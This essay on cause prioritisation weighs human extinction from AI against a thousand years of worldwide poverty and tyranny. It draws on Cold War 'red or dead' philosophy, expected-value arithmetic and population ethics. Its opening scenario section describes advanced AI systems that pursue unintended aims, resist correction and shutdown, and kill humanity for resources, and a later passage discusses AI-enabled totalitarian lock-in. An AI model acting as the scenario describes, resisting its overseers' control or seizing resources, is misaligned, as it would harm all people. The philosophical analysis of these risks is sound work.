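# Weighing human extinction from AI against a thousand years of poverty and tyranny

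## The two scenarios and how to compare them

Cause prioritisation is the study of where money and work do the most good. One dispute in the field is whether the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) kills every human being matters more than the risk that bad government keeps most of the world poor and unfree for a very long time. Some people think preventing extinction should come before every other aim, because extinction is irreversible. Others think that repairing the political failures behind lasting poverty and tyranny matters as much or more. The two sides rely on different kinds of evidence and sometimes use the same word to mean different things, so the comparison has to start by defining the scenarios and terms.

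### The scenarios

In the AI scenario, developers build systems that outperform people at nearly every mental task, and companies and governments come to depend on them to run factories, networks and armies. The systems pursue aims that their makers did not intend, and the makers can no longer correct them or switch them off. Everyone dies, either because people obstruct those aims or because the systems divert the land and energy that people need. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, gave the reasoning behind this scenario in an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog. He said that humans decide their own fate and that of chimpanzees through mental rather than physical ability, and that they might lose this control to a system that outperformed them at almost every task.

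Nothing like this has happened, and many people doubt that it could. The scenario is taken seriously partly because official scientific assessments now cover loss of control, which would come before it. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, review the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it brings, including loss of control. Over 100 experts contributed, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of the advisory panel. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes loss of control in its summary of the report as a hypothesised situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control, and regaining control would be difficult at best. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July,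 also includes the assessment of loss-of-control risk in its research agenda. Loss of control is still only hypothesised, and people could survive it, so it is not the same as extinction. But so many governments want scientists to assess the danger that it is at least a candidate for comparison.

In the political scenario, the thousand-year tyranny, governments across the world are predatory or repressive for ten centuries, or about forty generations. Most people are poor. They cannot vote their rulers out, sue them or publish criticism of them, and the rulers take whatever they produce beyond subsistence. They also marry, raise children and presumably have some good days. No single regime has to survive the whole period. A junta can fall to a party and the party to a dynasty, so long as each successor rules about as badly as the one before. At the end of the thousand years, people are still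 alive and the oppression stops. The recovery probability, *r*, is the chance that a good civilisation then returns.

### The terms

Extinction means the death of every human being, with no descendants left. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) notes that humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe must be dying out early. She adds that the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a disaster if beings with comparable intelligence and sentience take over. In her view, even a takeover by AI without sentience might not be an existential catastrophe if the AI went on to create large numbers of other beings who lived well. The AI scenario assumes there will be no such successors, so anyone who expects them is considering a different scenario, with a smaller loss.

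An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. By "potential" Ord means all the futures that remain open to humanity, including those that depend on technology nobody has invented yet, in a passage that *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future that becomes fixed:

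- extinction, a world without humans;
- unrecoverable collapse, a world without civilisation, for instance one in which a ruined environment reduces people to foraging for good;
- unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation stands but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

Lock-in is the fixing of a set of rulers, institutions or values for so long that later people cannot change them.

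Totalitarianism is one route to a dystopia of this kind. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes it as a form of autocracy in which the state enforces the complete subservience of the whole population through mass violence, surveillance, intrusive policing and an imposed ideology. Its examples include the Khmer Rouge, who murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years. 80,000 Hours uses "stable totalitarianism" somewhat loosely, both for such regimes that last for centuries and for those that last for ever. A thousand-year tyranny falls between the two.

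Political dysfunction is a much broader category than totalitarianism. It means a lasting failure of government that keeps people poor or unfree, such as predatory rule, corruption or the loss of checks on power. A kleptocracy that is too disorganised to spy on its citizens, for example, is dysfunctional but not totalitarian. The thousand-year tyranny is political dysfunction on the largest scale, and it may or may not involve totalitarian states.

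### Where a thousand-year tyranny falls

Human extinction from AI is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe. The tyranny is harder to classify, because Ord's categories depend on permanence, not on how much people suffer. In the introduction to *The Precipice*, he writes of a failed world "with no way back", and he excludes "new dark ages" because they fall short of that. A tyranny that ends after a thousand years and leaves enough knowledge, resources and people to build something better is such a dark age, so it would not be an existential catastrophe. It would certainly be a global catastrophe, a loose term that *Extinction of the human species*, a journal review, uses for events that could seriously damage human well-being across the world.

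The answer changes if the tyranny destroys what recovery depends on. If the rulers burned the libraries and exhausted the accessible metals and fuels, or left behind automated systems of control that nobody can dismantle, their fall would make little difference. The case would then belong with the unrecoverable dystopias, or with the collapses if civilisation itself has gone.

| Case | After a thousand years | Ord's category |
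|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | No people | Extinction |
| Tyranny ends, means of recovery survive | People, with a way back | None; a global catastrophe |
| Tyranny ends, means of recovery gone | People, with no way back | Unrecoverable dystopia or collapse |
| Tyranny never ends | People under the same order | Unrecoverable dystopia |

The table assumes that someone can see how the story ends. At the time nobody can, and Greaves's paper makes clear how much hangs on this. One could define an existential catastrophe by what actually follows, as an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. A world takeover that looked permanent and then crumbled would turn out never to have been an existential catastrophe. Greaves leans, without claiming proof, towards a definition by expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures weighted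 by their probabilities. An event *C* then qualifies if

*EV*(before *C*) − *EV*(with *C*) > α × [*EV*(before *C*) − *EV*(with immediate, painless extinction)],

where *EV* is the expected value of the future and α is some large fraction. She suggests 90% for α and thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

The loss from the thousand-year tyranny can be estimated roughly by setting the value of extinction at 0 and the expected value of the future without the tyranny at 1. This means ignoring the thousand years themselves and assuming that recovery restores everything, while failure to recover leaves a world worth no more than an empty one. If the chance of recovery is *r*, the tyranny leaves an expected value of *r* and destroys 1 − *r*. With α at 90%, it counts as an existential catastrophe if the chance of recovery is under 10%; with α at 50%, it counts if that chance is under 50%. The assumptions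 are crude, but they show that whether the same thousand years of tyranny count as an existential catastrophe can depend on what one could reasonably have expected when they began.

People living under the tyranny might be unable to tell whether it was permanent. Greaves describes a dictatorship that its subjects hope to overthrow, although AI technology has made it permanent and only the inner circle knows. The subjects could rationally keep hoping until the last of them died. On her preferred account, the catastrophe happens when the dictatorship takes over, not when people discover that it is permanent. Her formula therefore measures only what an event causes, excluding anything it merely reveals.

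Classifying the scenarios this way does not settle how bad each one is. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, points out that under the definitions of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Ord builds on, a disaster that causes mass suffering but that humanity can endure is not an existential risk. This has the uncomfortable result that genocide is excluded by definition. A reader who takes "existential" to mean "most important" will therefore have ranked the scenarios before comparing them.

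### Three questions

Comparing the two scenarios involves three questions: which outcome is worse, which is likelier, and where further effort would do more good. Arguments about priorities often treat an answer to one as an answer to another, but a risk can rank high on one question and low on another. An asteroid that killed everyone would be exactly as deadly as an AI that did so, yet Ord thinks the risks humanity creates for itself now exceed the natural ones. The heat death of the universe would end everything and is about as certain as anything in the distant future, but no amount of work will prevent it.

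80,000 Hours considers separately how bad stable totalitarianism would be, how likely it is, how many people work on it, and how hard it is to make progress. It says the outcome might be as bad as extinction or even worse, but places work on it somewhat below its highest priorities, mainly because it seems less likely than some other catastrophes. Almost nobody works on the problem directly, which favours the work, but progress looks hard, which counts against it. Separating these judgments is useful even to readers who reject them all, because it lets them see which one they are disputing.

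### The sum that joins them

The standard way to combine the answers is a short multiplication:

**benefit of work = change in probability × size of loss**

The comparison rests on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a driver can pay £5 to park, or park without paying and run a one-in-ten chance of a £60 fine. The expected cost of not paying is 0.1 × £60, or £6. The driver loses either £60 or nothing on any given day, but the average over many days is £6 a day. A £5 ticket removes that expected cost, so it is worth buying. If wardens came by only one day in twenty, the expected cost would be £3 and the ticket would not be worth buying. A driver parks often enough for the losses to approach the average, but extinction can happen only once, which is one reason some philosophers want a different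 rule for tiny chances of enormous losses.

The size of the loss is the difference in value between the future with the catastrophe and the future without it. Moral arguments bear on it most directly, such as those about whether people who will never be born count or whether suffering weighs more than happiness. History is also relevant, because the loss from a tyranny depends on how long it lasts and on *r*, and there is some historical evidence about how oppressive orders end. Surveys of moral judgment show how people rank the outcomes, which is evidence about what they value, but it is evidence about what is valuable only on some views.

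The change in probability is the chance of the catastrophe without the extra work minus the chance with it. It measures the effect of a further unit of money or labour. The overall probability of the catastrophe only limits how large this change can be, since no programme can reduce a 1% risk by more than one percentage point. Within that limit, a likely danger may be almost impossible to reduce, while modest effort may reduce an unlikely one. Forecasts and historical frequencies help estimate the overall probability, but calculating the change requires estimates of what particular research, campaigns or reforms achieve.

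There is more direct evidence for estimating the probability of tyranny than of extinction from AI. Ord told Fitch that accurately estimating the chance of a one-in-a-hundred outcome might take a thousand trials, but an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to run a second one. Forecasters of AI extinction therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, and he concedes that the resulting probabilities are less certain than those scientists are used to. Tyranny has a long historical record, but no recorded case covered the whole world or had advanced AI to help it last.

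For equal amounts of money, then, work against extinction does more good if

Δ*p*(extinction) × *L*(extinction) > Δ*p*(tyranny) × *L*(tyranny),

where Δ*p* is the reduction in probability and *L* the loss. Take an invented figure and say that extinction would be fifty times the greater loss. A million pounds spent against tyranny would then have to lower its probability fifty times as much as a million spent against extinction in order to draw level. Perhaps it would. Someone who has shown that extinction is worse has not yet shown that it deserves the money, and the same goes for someone who has shown that tyranny is likelier.

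The formula needs two adjustments before it fits political work. Reformers often cannot prevent a bad period, but they can make it shorter or milder, or leave the survivors better placed to rebuild. This reduces the loss but not its probability, so the benefit is the probability multiplied by the reduction in the loss. Halving the length of a tyranny is therefore worth ten times as much if the tyranny is ten times as likely.

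The other adjustment is for work that affects both dangers, and it requires knowing how AI and politics affect each other. 80,000 Hours warns that totalitarian rulers might take control of global institutions with the power to monitor and enforce rules on dangerous technology. To value such an institution, one would add up its effects on both scenarios. A monitoring regime that made AI safer but also helped a dictator rule would have a positive value in one term and a negative value in the other.

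## The argument that survivors leave room for recovery

Nobody has measured how many times worse extinction would be than a thousand-year tyranny. People who think it would be vastly worse usually rely on the survivor argument, which holds that a disaster that leaves people alive is far less bad than extinction because the survivors may recover. Philosophers worked out much of this argument during the Cold War, when they were comparing nuclear war with Soviet rule over the whole world. The popular version of the question was whether it would be better to be red or dead.

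### Russell and Hook

Bertrand Russell (1961) devoted a chapter of *Has Man a Future?* to Patrick Henry's cry from the time of the American War of Independence, "Give me Liberty, or give me Death". Some anti-communists had revived it to mean that a world without people would be better than a communist one. Russell, a British philosopher who campaigned against nuclear weapons, thought Henry was right in his own case, because his death might have brought liberty closer for other people. He thought a nuclear war could not do that. It might end the species or leave scattered bands of plunderers, and at best it would produce tight despotisms that rationed every necessity of life.

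Even if communism were as bad as its worst enemies say, he wrote, later generations could still improve it, and a Stalinist who feared an anti-communist victory should reason the same way. People had, in time, reformed or overthrown many dreadful tyrannies. "While men continue to exist, improvement is possible", he argued, but nobody can build anything on a world of corpses.

Russell says that improvement is possible, but he does not say that it is likely or how long it would take. His evidence is one sentence about past tyrannies, and it names none of them. The possibility of improvement is enough to distinguish poverty and tyranny from extinction, since the dead have no chance of it, but it does not show that the difference is large.

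Russell's opening chapter explains why he thought the gap mattered. He imagines the last man pleading before Osiris, the Egyptian judge of the dead, that the end of the species is regrettable. Most people have lived in hardship and excessive toil since the invention of agriculture, so the man cannot plead that human life has been happy. Russell rests the plea on what people could still achieve if they had time. On that view, a thousand years of poverty and oppression would look much like most of recorded history, and he did not regard that history as a reason to let the species end.

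Sidney Hook (1962), an American philosopher who had debated Russell at length in *The New Leader*, argued the other side in *The Cold War and the West*, a symposium in the magazine *Partisan Review*. He spent much of his contribution denying that the West faced this choice. He did not believe that nuclear war would probably destroy mankind, and he expected no such war so long as the West was ready to defend itself with nuclear weapons. He considered it "criminal folly" to disarm unilaterally and accept communism everywhere as a result. The West could then end up both red and dead, as he put it, because the Chinese communists, once they had nuclear weapons, might be less peaceable towards the Kremlin than the West had been.

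Hook also doubted that people could recover their freedom afterwards. While Hitler was in power, some countries were still free or hostile to him. But a communist government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons, Hook argued, could order a community to hand over its entire resistance movement or be destroyed at once. People who had disarmed to survive would have the same reason to comply. They would see no sense in resisting, since nobody could survive a refusal, and would urge the fighters to give themselves up to save the women and children.

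This objection is more serious than the dispute over how likely war was. If people will always submit rather than face annihilation, a ruler who can credibly threaten it never has to give up power, so the preference for survival also preserves the tyranny. None of the tyrants in Russell's history could make that threat to the whole world. But the threat works best against open rebellion. It protects the tyranny less well against the ruler's own generals or a successor who no longer believes in the system, and Russell had said that some tyrannies were reformed while others were overthrown.

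The symposium also includes the remark that a strong, free and open society outside the Soviet borders would always unsettle the Soviet regime and attract those of its people who still loved freedom. If that is right, world domination would remove one of the main pressures for reform. The Soviet Union collapsed thirty years after Russell's book, but it had rich and free rivals throughout, so its fall does not show what would have happened without them.

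The symposium *The Cold War and the West* also includes the argument that a policy of "better red than dead" would probably mean accepting near-certain communist domination while lifting the threat of nuclear war for only a few decades, until the communist powers fell out with each other. Some risk of nuclear destruction would remain under any policy, so the practical problem was how to balance it against the risk of communist expansion. This weakens the survivor argument in a way Russell did not consider, because a tyranny that keeps the weapons may still kill everyone later, and that chance lowers the probability of recovery.

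### McMahan's premises

The philosopher Jefferson McMahan, in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, an essay published in 1986, set the dispute out as a numbered argument. He thought that "red or dead" was too narrow a question, because people who asked it were usually thinking of themselves or their own country and left out everyone elsewhere and everyone yet to be born. His argument, slightly shortened, runs as follows:

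1. Nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination (a) where future generations are concerned, (b) for people in the United States and the allied countries that would be drawn into the war, and (c) for everyone else, including the Soviets.
2. It is therefore considerably more important to prevent nuclear war than to prevent Soviet domination.
3. Nuclear deterrence will very probably prevent Soviet domination, but it carries a significant probability of nuclear war, even within about thirty years.
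4. If the United States gave up its nuclear weapons and relied on other forces, nuclear war would become less likely and Soviet domination more likely, but the second probability would not rise by significantly more than the first fell.
5. The other bad effects of the change, even together with the greater chance of domination, would not outweigh this gain.
6. A policy that makes a very bad outcome less likely is better than its rival, even if it makes a significantly less bad outcome more likely, so long as the conditions in premises 4 and 5 hold.
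7. Unilateral nuclear disarmament with a non-nuclear defence is therefore better than the present policy of deterrence.

McMahan did not claim that disarmament was the best policy, and he left open the option of keeping a much smaller arsenal. His argument weighs the probability of each outcome together with the loss it would bring, and the choice between AI and tyranny requires the same comparison. He noted that the wider the gap in premise 2, the larger the increase in the chance of domination one should accept for a given reduction in the chance of war.

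He defended premise 1b by arguing that a nuclear war would probably kill most people in the West, and that most of those people would find life under Soviet rule worth living, as most people already under it did. He argued that anyone who disagreed could still choose to die, but a war would give no choice to those who preferred to live. He thought Soviet domination of the world might leave people in poorer countries no worse off than they already were. He asked readers whether they would rather be a dissident in Poland in the early 1980s or in Iran under the Shah.

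Premises 3 and 4 are strategic judgments, and they are the easiest to dispute. McMahan gave several reasons why deterrence might end in war, including false alarms and the growing incentive to strike first. He admitted that the effect of disarmament on the risk of Soviet nuclear blackmail was speculative. He thought a blackmailer would frighten other countries into arming and would face insurmountable problems controlling a country as large and hostile as the United States, whereas Hook had thought a few ultimatums would be enough. The philosopher Gregory Kavka disputed premise 6, preferring whichever policy gave the better chance of avoiding both disasters.

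McMahan spent most of his effort on premise 1a. Nuclear war could cause extinction, although most scientists thought this unlikely when he wrote the essay in 1983. He held that it is considerably more important for future generations to exist than to be free of Soviet domination. The obvious reply is that people who never exist lose nothing, while people born under a tyranny lose a great deal. On this view, concern for our descendants gives us a reason to spare them domination but not to make sure they are born.

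McMahan's answer drew on the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit. If the Soviets took over the world, different people would meet and marry, and even the couples who would have married anyway would conceive at different times and have different children. Eventually nobody alive would have existed without the takeover. If their lives were worth living, they could not complain that the takeover had made them worse off, because without it they would never have lived. The reason to prevent their domination must therefore be impersonal, based on which world is better. He thought that in impersonal terms it must matter more that people exist with lives worth living than that they escape Soviet rule, "especially since Soviet domination could not be expected to last forever".

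He makes the survivor argument only in that clause of his essay, and he offers no evidence for it. He hardly needs any, because if life under the tyranny is worth living, even a tyranny that never ends is better than an empty world, and recovery would only make the difference larger. Russell needed the hope of improvement much more, because he had granted for the sake of argument that communism might be as bad as its worst enemies said.

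McMahan then gave several arguments that the existence of future people matters. One is that people's lives would lose much of their meaning if they expected to be the last generation, because they count on later people to finish what they have begun. This concerns only people already alive, so he added that the development of human culture might have value of its own. His more ambitious argument starts from the claim, which he thought uncontroversial, that it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be worse than no life at all. He argued that the best explanation is that creating that person would harm them. If a wretched life harms the person who lives it, a good life must be a benefit, and there is a moral reason to benefit people.

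McMahan considered several ways to block the last step. One is the rule that an act cannot be wrong unless there is or will be someone for whom it is bad or worse. This rule would condemn creating the wretched person but permit failing to create the happy one. His counterexample is a policy that slightly benefits people now but lowers the quality of life in the distant future. The policy also changes who is born, so it is worse for nobody who ever lives, yet it seems plainly wrong. Moral theories still disagree about whether unborn people count in this way, and this is one of the main disputes between them.

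He saw that the argument from benefits also had an implication almost nobody accepts. If every additional good life counted equally, failing to settle a second planet would be as bad as extinction, because about half of all possible future people would never exist. He used his earlier points to explain why extinction would be worse. It would end the development of culture and take much of the meaning from the lives of the people who saw it coming, while staying on one planet would do neither.

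### From the 99% war to superintelligence

Parfit gave the best-known comparison in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to consider peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to say the bigger difference was between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. The Earth will remain habitable for perhaps a billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so killing the last 1% would also prevent nearly all the history that people might otherwise have had.

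Parfit's conclusion assumes that the surviving 1% would rebuild. If they had only an even chance, the war that killed 99% of people would destroy about half of the expected future, and killing the survivors too would destroy about the same amount again. If their chance were nine in ten, killing the survivors would destroy about nine times as much of the expected future as the 99% war.

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, makes the AI version of the argument in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He writes that however much harm the worst climate change, an artificial pandemic or a nuclear war might do, "many islands of civilization" would remain intact and could rebuild. A superintelligent AI that turned against people "may well leave no survivors", and even Mars may not be safe. As in the AI scenario, it would do so because people compete with it for resources and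 could get in its way. Buterin calls this a speculative hypothesis but says it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny.

The survivor argument can rank disasters only after someone has decided which of them leave survivors, and opinion on that has shifted within a few decades. Russell and McMahan saw nuclear war as the disaster that might leave nobody alive, while Buterin counts it among those that people survive. The evidence did not move steadily in that direction. McMahan reported in an endnote that scientists had developed the theory of nuclear winter after he wrote his essay, and that it had persuaded them that extinction was much more likely than they had suspected.

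The argument that survivors of a war could recover also does not carry over easily to people living under tyranny. The survivors of Parfit's war face hunger and lost knowledge, but nobody is trying to stop them from rebuilding. The subjects of a tyranny have food, roads and schools of some kind, but their government's survival depends on their failure to recover.

Buterin describes how that government might last. Later in *My techno-optimism* he quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away", about the limits on what a ruler can see and control. Past empires always had some distant corner where a regime's opponents could hide, regroup and eventually improve things. He fears that AI will remove those corners by making surveillance cheap, and that robot armies will replace soldiers who might have refused an order. A totalitarian regime might then stay "locked in" for ever.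 Buterin therefore expects islands of civilisation to survive a war but doubts that any would exist under an AI-backed dictator. If he is right about both, recovery from a nuclear war is much likelier than recovery from that kind of tyranny.

### The arithmetic

A short calculation shows how much the survivor argument depends on the chance of recovery. The unit is a good century, meaning a hundred years of normal human life. Let *T* be the number of good centuries ahead if neither disaster happens, and *q* the quality of life under the tyranny, where 1 is normal life, 0 is no better or worse than not living, and negative values are worse than not living. As before, *r* is the probability of recovery.

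Extinction loses all *T* centuries. The tyranny lasts for ten centuries and loses a fraction 1 − *q* of each. With probability *r* a good civilisation then returns and the loss stops there. With probability 1 − *r* it never returns, and life goes on at quality *q* for the remaining *T* − 10 centuries. The expected loss from the tyranny is therefore

**(1 − *q*) × [10 + (1 − *r*) × (*T* − 10)].**

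Suppose humanity has a million years ahead of it, so that *T* is 10,000, and life under the tyranny is neutral. If recovery is certain, humanity loses 10 good centuries to the tyranny but would lose 10,000 to extinction, which makes extinction 1,000 times worse. If the chance of recovery is 99%, the expected loss from the tyranny rises to 10 centuries plus 1% of the other 9,990, or 109.9, and extinction is only about 91 times worse. The table shows how many times greater the loss from extinction is under these and other assumptions.

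| Recovery probability *r* | *T* = 10,000, *q* = 0.5 | *T* = 10,000, *q* = 0 | *T* = 10,000, *q* = −1 | *T* = 100, *q* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 182 | 91 | 45 | 9.2 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

With a million years ahead, the steepest fall is between the first two rows. A one-in-a-hundred chance that civilisation never recovers adds an expected loss of 99.9 good centuries, about ten times the loss from the thousand years of tyranny. Anyone who says extinction is a thousand times worse therefore assumes that recovery is certain, and nobody has grounds for that much confidence about a kind of regime that has never existed.

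A longer future does not restore the large multiples when recovery is uncertain. With certain recovery and neutral lives, Parfit's billion years, or ten million centuries, would make extinction a million times worse than the tyranny. But at *r* = 0.99 the multiple is just under 100, only slightly more than the 91 for a future a thousand times shorter. As *T* grows, the multiple approaches 1 ÷ [(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)] and never passes it. The enormous numbers of possible future people often cited in these arguments increase the loss from both outcomes, because a tyranny that does not end well spoils the same future that extinction would remove.

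Even if recovery is certain, the gap between extinction and the tyranny is smaller if humanity's future would be short. If other dangers gave humanity a 1% chance of dying out each century, it could expect to last about 100 more centuries, so extinction now would be only about ten times worse than the tyranny. People who think the world will stay dangerous for a long time should therefore use a fairly small *T*, unless they also expect the danger to pass eventually.

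The quality of life decides whether the ranking can reverse. If *q* is above 0, extinction is the greater loss even if nobody ever recovers, which is the position McMahan took. If *q* is −1, so that each century under the tyranny is as bad as a normal century is good, and the chance of recovery is one half, extinction loses 10,000 good centuries and the tyranny loses 10,010, which is practically a tie. If lives are three times as bad as normal life is good, the chance of recovery must be about three in four for the losses to be equal. *The Quick and the Dead*, an essay that discusses Russell's side of the nuclear debate, argues against any such reversal because no world could be worse than having no world. A reader who agrees will never count the later centuries of misery in favour of extinction. McMahan could not agree so easily, since he accepted that some lives are worse than no life.

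The survivor argument is therefore overwhelming if recovery is nearly certain and the future is long, fairly weak if the chance of recovery is even, and mistaken if the tyranny makes life bad enough and is hard enough to escape. History provides some evidence on *r* and *q* but almost none on *T*. The formula also simplifies by assuming that enough extra time can make up for any loss of quality. McMahan rejected that assumption because he thought that once life is poor enough, no number of extra lives could make up for a further decline.

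With *T* at 10,000, neutral lives and a 90% chance of recovery, cutting the tyranny from ten centuries to five saves 4.5 good centuries, while raising the chance of recovery from 90% to 91% saves 99.9. On these figures, a reformer who could do only one of the two should protect what later generations would need to rebuild, such as archives, skills or a place the rulers do not control, even if that did not shorten the tyranny.

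### The people who die before the recovery

A woman born in the third century of the tyranny will live and die under it. She gains nothing if people can vote and publish freely seven hundred years later, and the same is true for most of the forty or so generations. To some readers, the survivor argument seems to disregard these people.

Part of this objection does not apply to the argument. In the formula, the ten centuries of tyranny count in full whether or not recovery follows, so later happiness does not cancel the woman's loss. Russell and McMahan were comparing two disasters, and neither said the lesser one would be tolerable. She needs a government that treats her decently, which she would not have under the tyranny. Extinction would not help her either, because she would never be born.

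The hope of recovery may even be a small consolation to people living under the tyranny. McMahan argued that people's lives gain meaning from the expectation that others will carry on what they have begun. If he is right, a dissident who hides a banned book for her grandchildren has a source of meaning that the last generation before extinction would lack, provided she believes that the regime could fall.

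McMahan also answers that people who would rather be dead than dominated can still choose to die. This is much less convincing for a thousand-year tyranny, because a child cannot make that choice and a prisoner may be unable to carry it out. Subjects also cannot count on being left alive. Hook wrote that submitting to tyranny sometimes does as much harm as fighting it, and gave the example of the Holocaust, in which submission did not save the victims.

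The objection is strongest when *q* is below zero. McMahan held that it is wrong, other things being equal, to create a person whose life will be worse than none. Under a tyranny of that kind, keeping humanity going means creating about forty generations of such people so that others can live well afterwards. With *q* at −1 and certain recovery, the formula still makes extinction 500 times worse, because the tyranny loses 20 good centuries and extinction loses 10,000. This result offsets one group's misery with another group's happiness. A person might accept a painful operation for the sake of a healthy old age, but someone born in the tyranny's third century would suffer without living to enjoy the recovery.

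## What counts as a loss under different moral theories

Adding up good centuries is only valid if a good life counts the same whoever lives it and one person's happiness can make up for another's misery. Many moral theories reject at least one of these assumptions, and under some of them the thousand-year tyranny is worse than extinction.

### Dying out and being gone

In 2025 the philosopher Émile Torres classified the possible positions on extinction by an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. Torres separates going extinct, the process in which people suffer and die, from being extinct, the state in which nobody is left. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be terrible for an AI to kill eight billion people, but they disagree about whether it also matters that nobody would exist afterwards.

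On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves, so nothing bad would have happened if everyone freely chose not to have children and the species faded out. On further-loss views, the absence of people afterward is an additional loss because of the happiness, art or knowledge that will never exist, and many people who hold these views think this loss is much larger than the suffering and deaths. Pro-extinctionists think an empty world would be better than a populated one, usually because nobody in it would suffer. Most of them still condemn killing people to bring it about. David Benatar, for example, accepts only an extinction in which people stop having children.

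Torres leans towards an equivalence view but still thinks extinction by AI would be unimaginably terrible, partly because people who knew the end was coming would lose the comfort that life goes on for others. This classification, however, covers only extinction. Comparing extinction with tyranny also requires a way to count the harm to people living under tyranny, and people who agree on how to judge a world without people can disagree on how to count this harm.

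### The total view

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more welfare, added up over everyone who ever lives. Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it, and it is negative if the life is worse than none. Nearly all the lives at stake in extinction are future lives. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated in 1983 that if humanity lasted another ten million years, with a steady population and hundred-year lives, there would be 500 trillion more people. That is over 60,000 for each person alive today.

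The loss formula behind the survivor argument adds up welfare as the total view does, so both rank the two outcomes the same way. On both, extinction is worse unless life under the tyranny is bad enough, and escape unlikely enough, to outweigh the good future that might follow.

Population size also matters on the total view, because a crowded tyranny in which lives are barely worth living could contain more total welfare than a small, free and prosperous world. This is an instance of Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Many philosophers reject the total view for this reason.

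Some of them prefer a critical-level view, on which a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some level *c*. The value of a population is then the sum of (*w* − *c*) over everyone in it, where *w* is each person's welfare. Suppose a normal life scores 1, a life under the tyranny 0.1, and *c* is 0.2. Each life under the tyranny then counts as −0.1 even though the person is glad to be alive, and a tyranny that never ends is worse than extinction. The drawback of this view is that adding enough people with slightly good lives counts as worse than adding a few people in torment.

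Prioritarians give extra weight to gains and losses among the worst off. Whether this favours work against poverty and tyranny over work against extinction depends on whether the lives in question are worth living. For example, a weighting might leave 0 and 1 unchanged but count a life at 0.25 as 0.5 and a life at −1 as −2. Poor lives that are still worth living would then add more value than on the total view, making the tyranny look better compared with extinction, while miserable lives would count more heavily against the tyranny.

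### Person-affecting views

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. People who are never born lose nothing, so extinction is a loss only to people now alive. Jan Narveson concluded in the 1960s that nobody has a duty to keep the species going.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the average remaining life of people alive today at 40 years. Eight billion people would therefore lose about 320 billion years of life to extinction. If the population stayed at eight billion, people would live a total of 8,000 billion years under a thousand-year tyranny. If those years were half as good as normal ones, the loss would equal 4,000 billion normal years, or 12.5 times the loss from extinction. On this count, the tyranny is worse than extinction if it lowers the quality of life by more than 4%.

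But this compares each person under the tyranny with a free life she could never have had. As McMahan argued about Soviet rule, a political upheaval eventually changes who is born. If reformers fail to prevent the tyranny and a woman born in its third century has a life worth living, their failure is not worse for her.

A strict person-affecting view therefore excludes almost all the harm to later generations, leaving the loss to people already alive when the tyranny begins. If they lose half the value of their remaining 40 years, their total loss is the equivalent of 160 billion years, and extinction is worse, but only by a factor of two. The chance of recovery makes no difference, since none of them would live to see it.

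This argument does not excuse the tyrants. A policeman who beats the woman harms her, because she already exists and would be better off if he didn't. The argument applies only to choices made before she was conceived, and many people cannot accept it even there. They prefer the comparison by which the tyranny is 12.5 times worse, which sets each generation's fate against the decent life that people at that time might have had, whoever they turned out to be.

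Many people who hold person-affecting views think it wrong to create a miserable person but see no duty to create a happy one. Suppose life under the tyranny is worse than no life at all, and each year of it scores −0.1. People alive at the start lose the equivalent of 352 billion normal years, and the misery of those born later adds 768 billion. The total is 3.5 times the loss from extinction, and on this view the good lives that follow a recovery don't reduce it.

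### Bostrom on the interests of existing people

Bostrom's paper follows a person-affecting view through to a startling conclusion about AI. He assumes that a superintelligence that went well would cure ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which works out at about 1,400 more years of life on average. Let *x* be the probability that it kills everyone instead. Building it at once lengthens the average life if

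(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

He then allows for delay, which gives researchers time to make the AI safer while people go on dying, at a rate he gives as 170,000 a day. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay in his basic model is about eight months. Giving priority to the worst off, which usually supports political reform, here generally supports a shorter wait for a technology that might kill them. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from the gamble and often less time to wait for better odds.

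In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but thought it might be one voice in a "moral parliament" of several theories. One commenter reran his basic model assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years, and existing people could still expect about 1,000 years of life. So the short delays depend on giving future people almost no weight.

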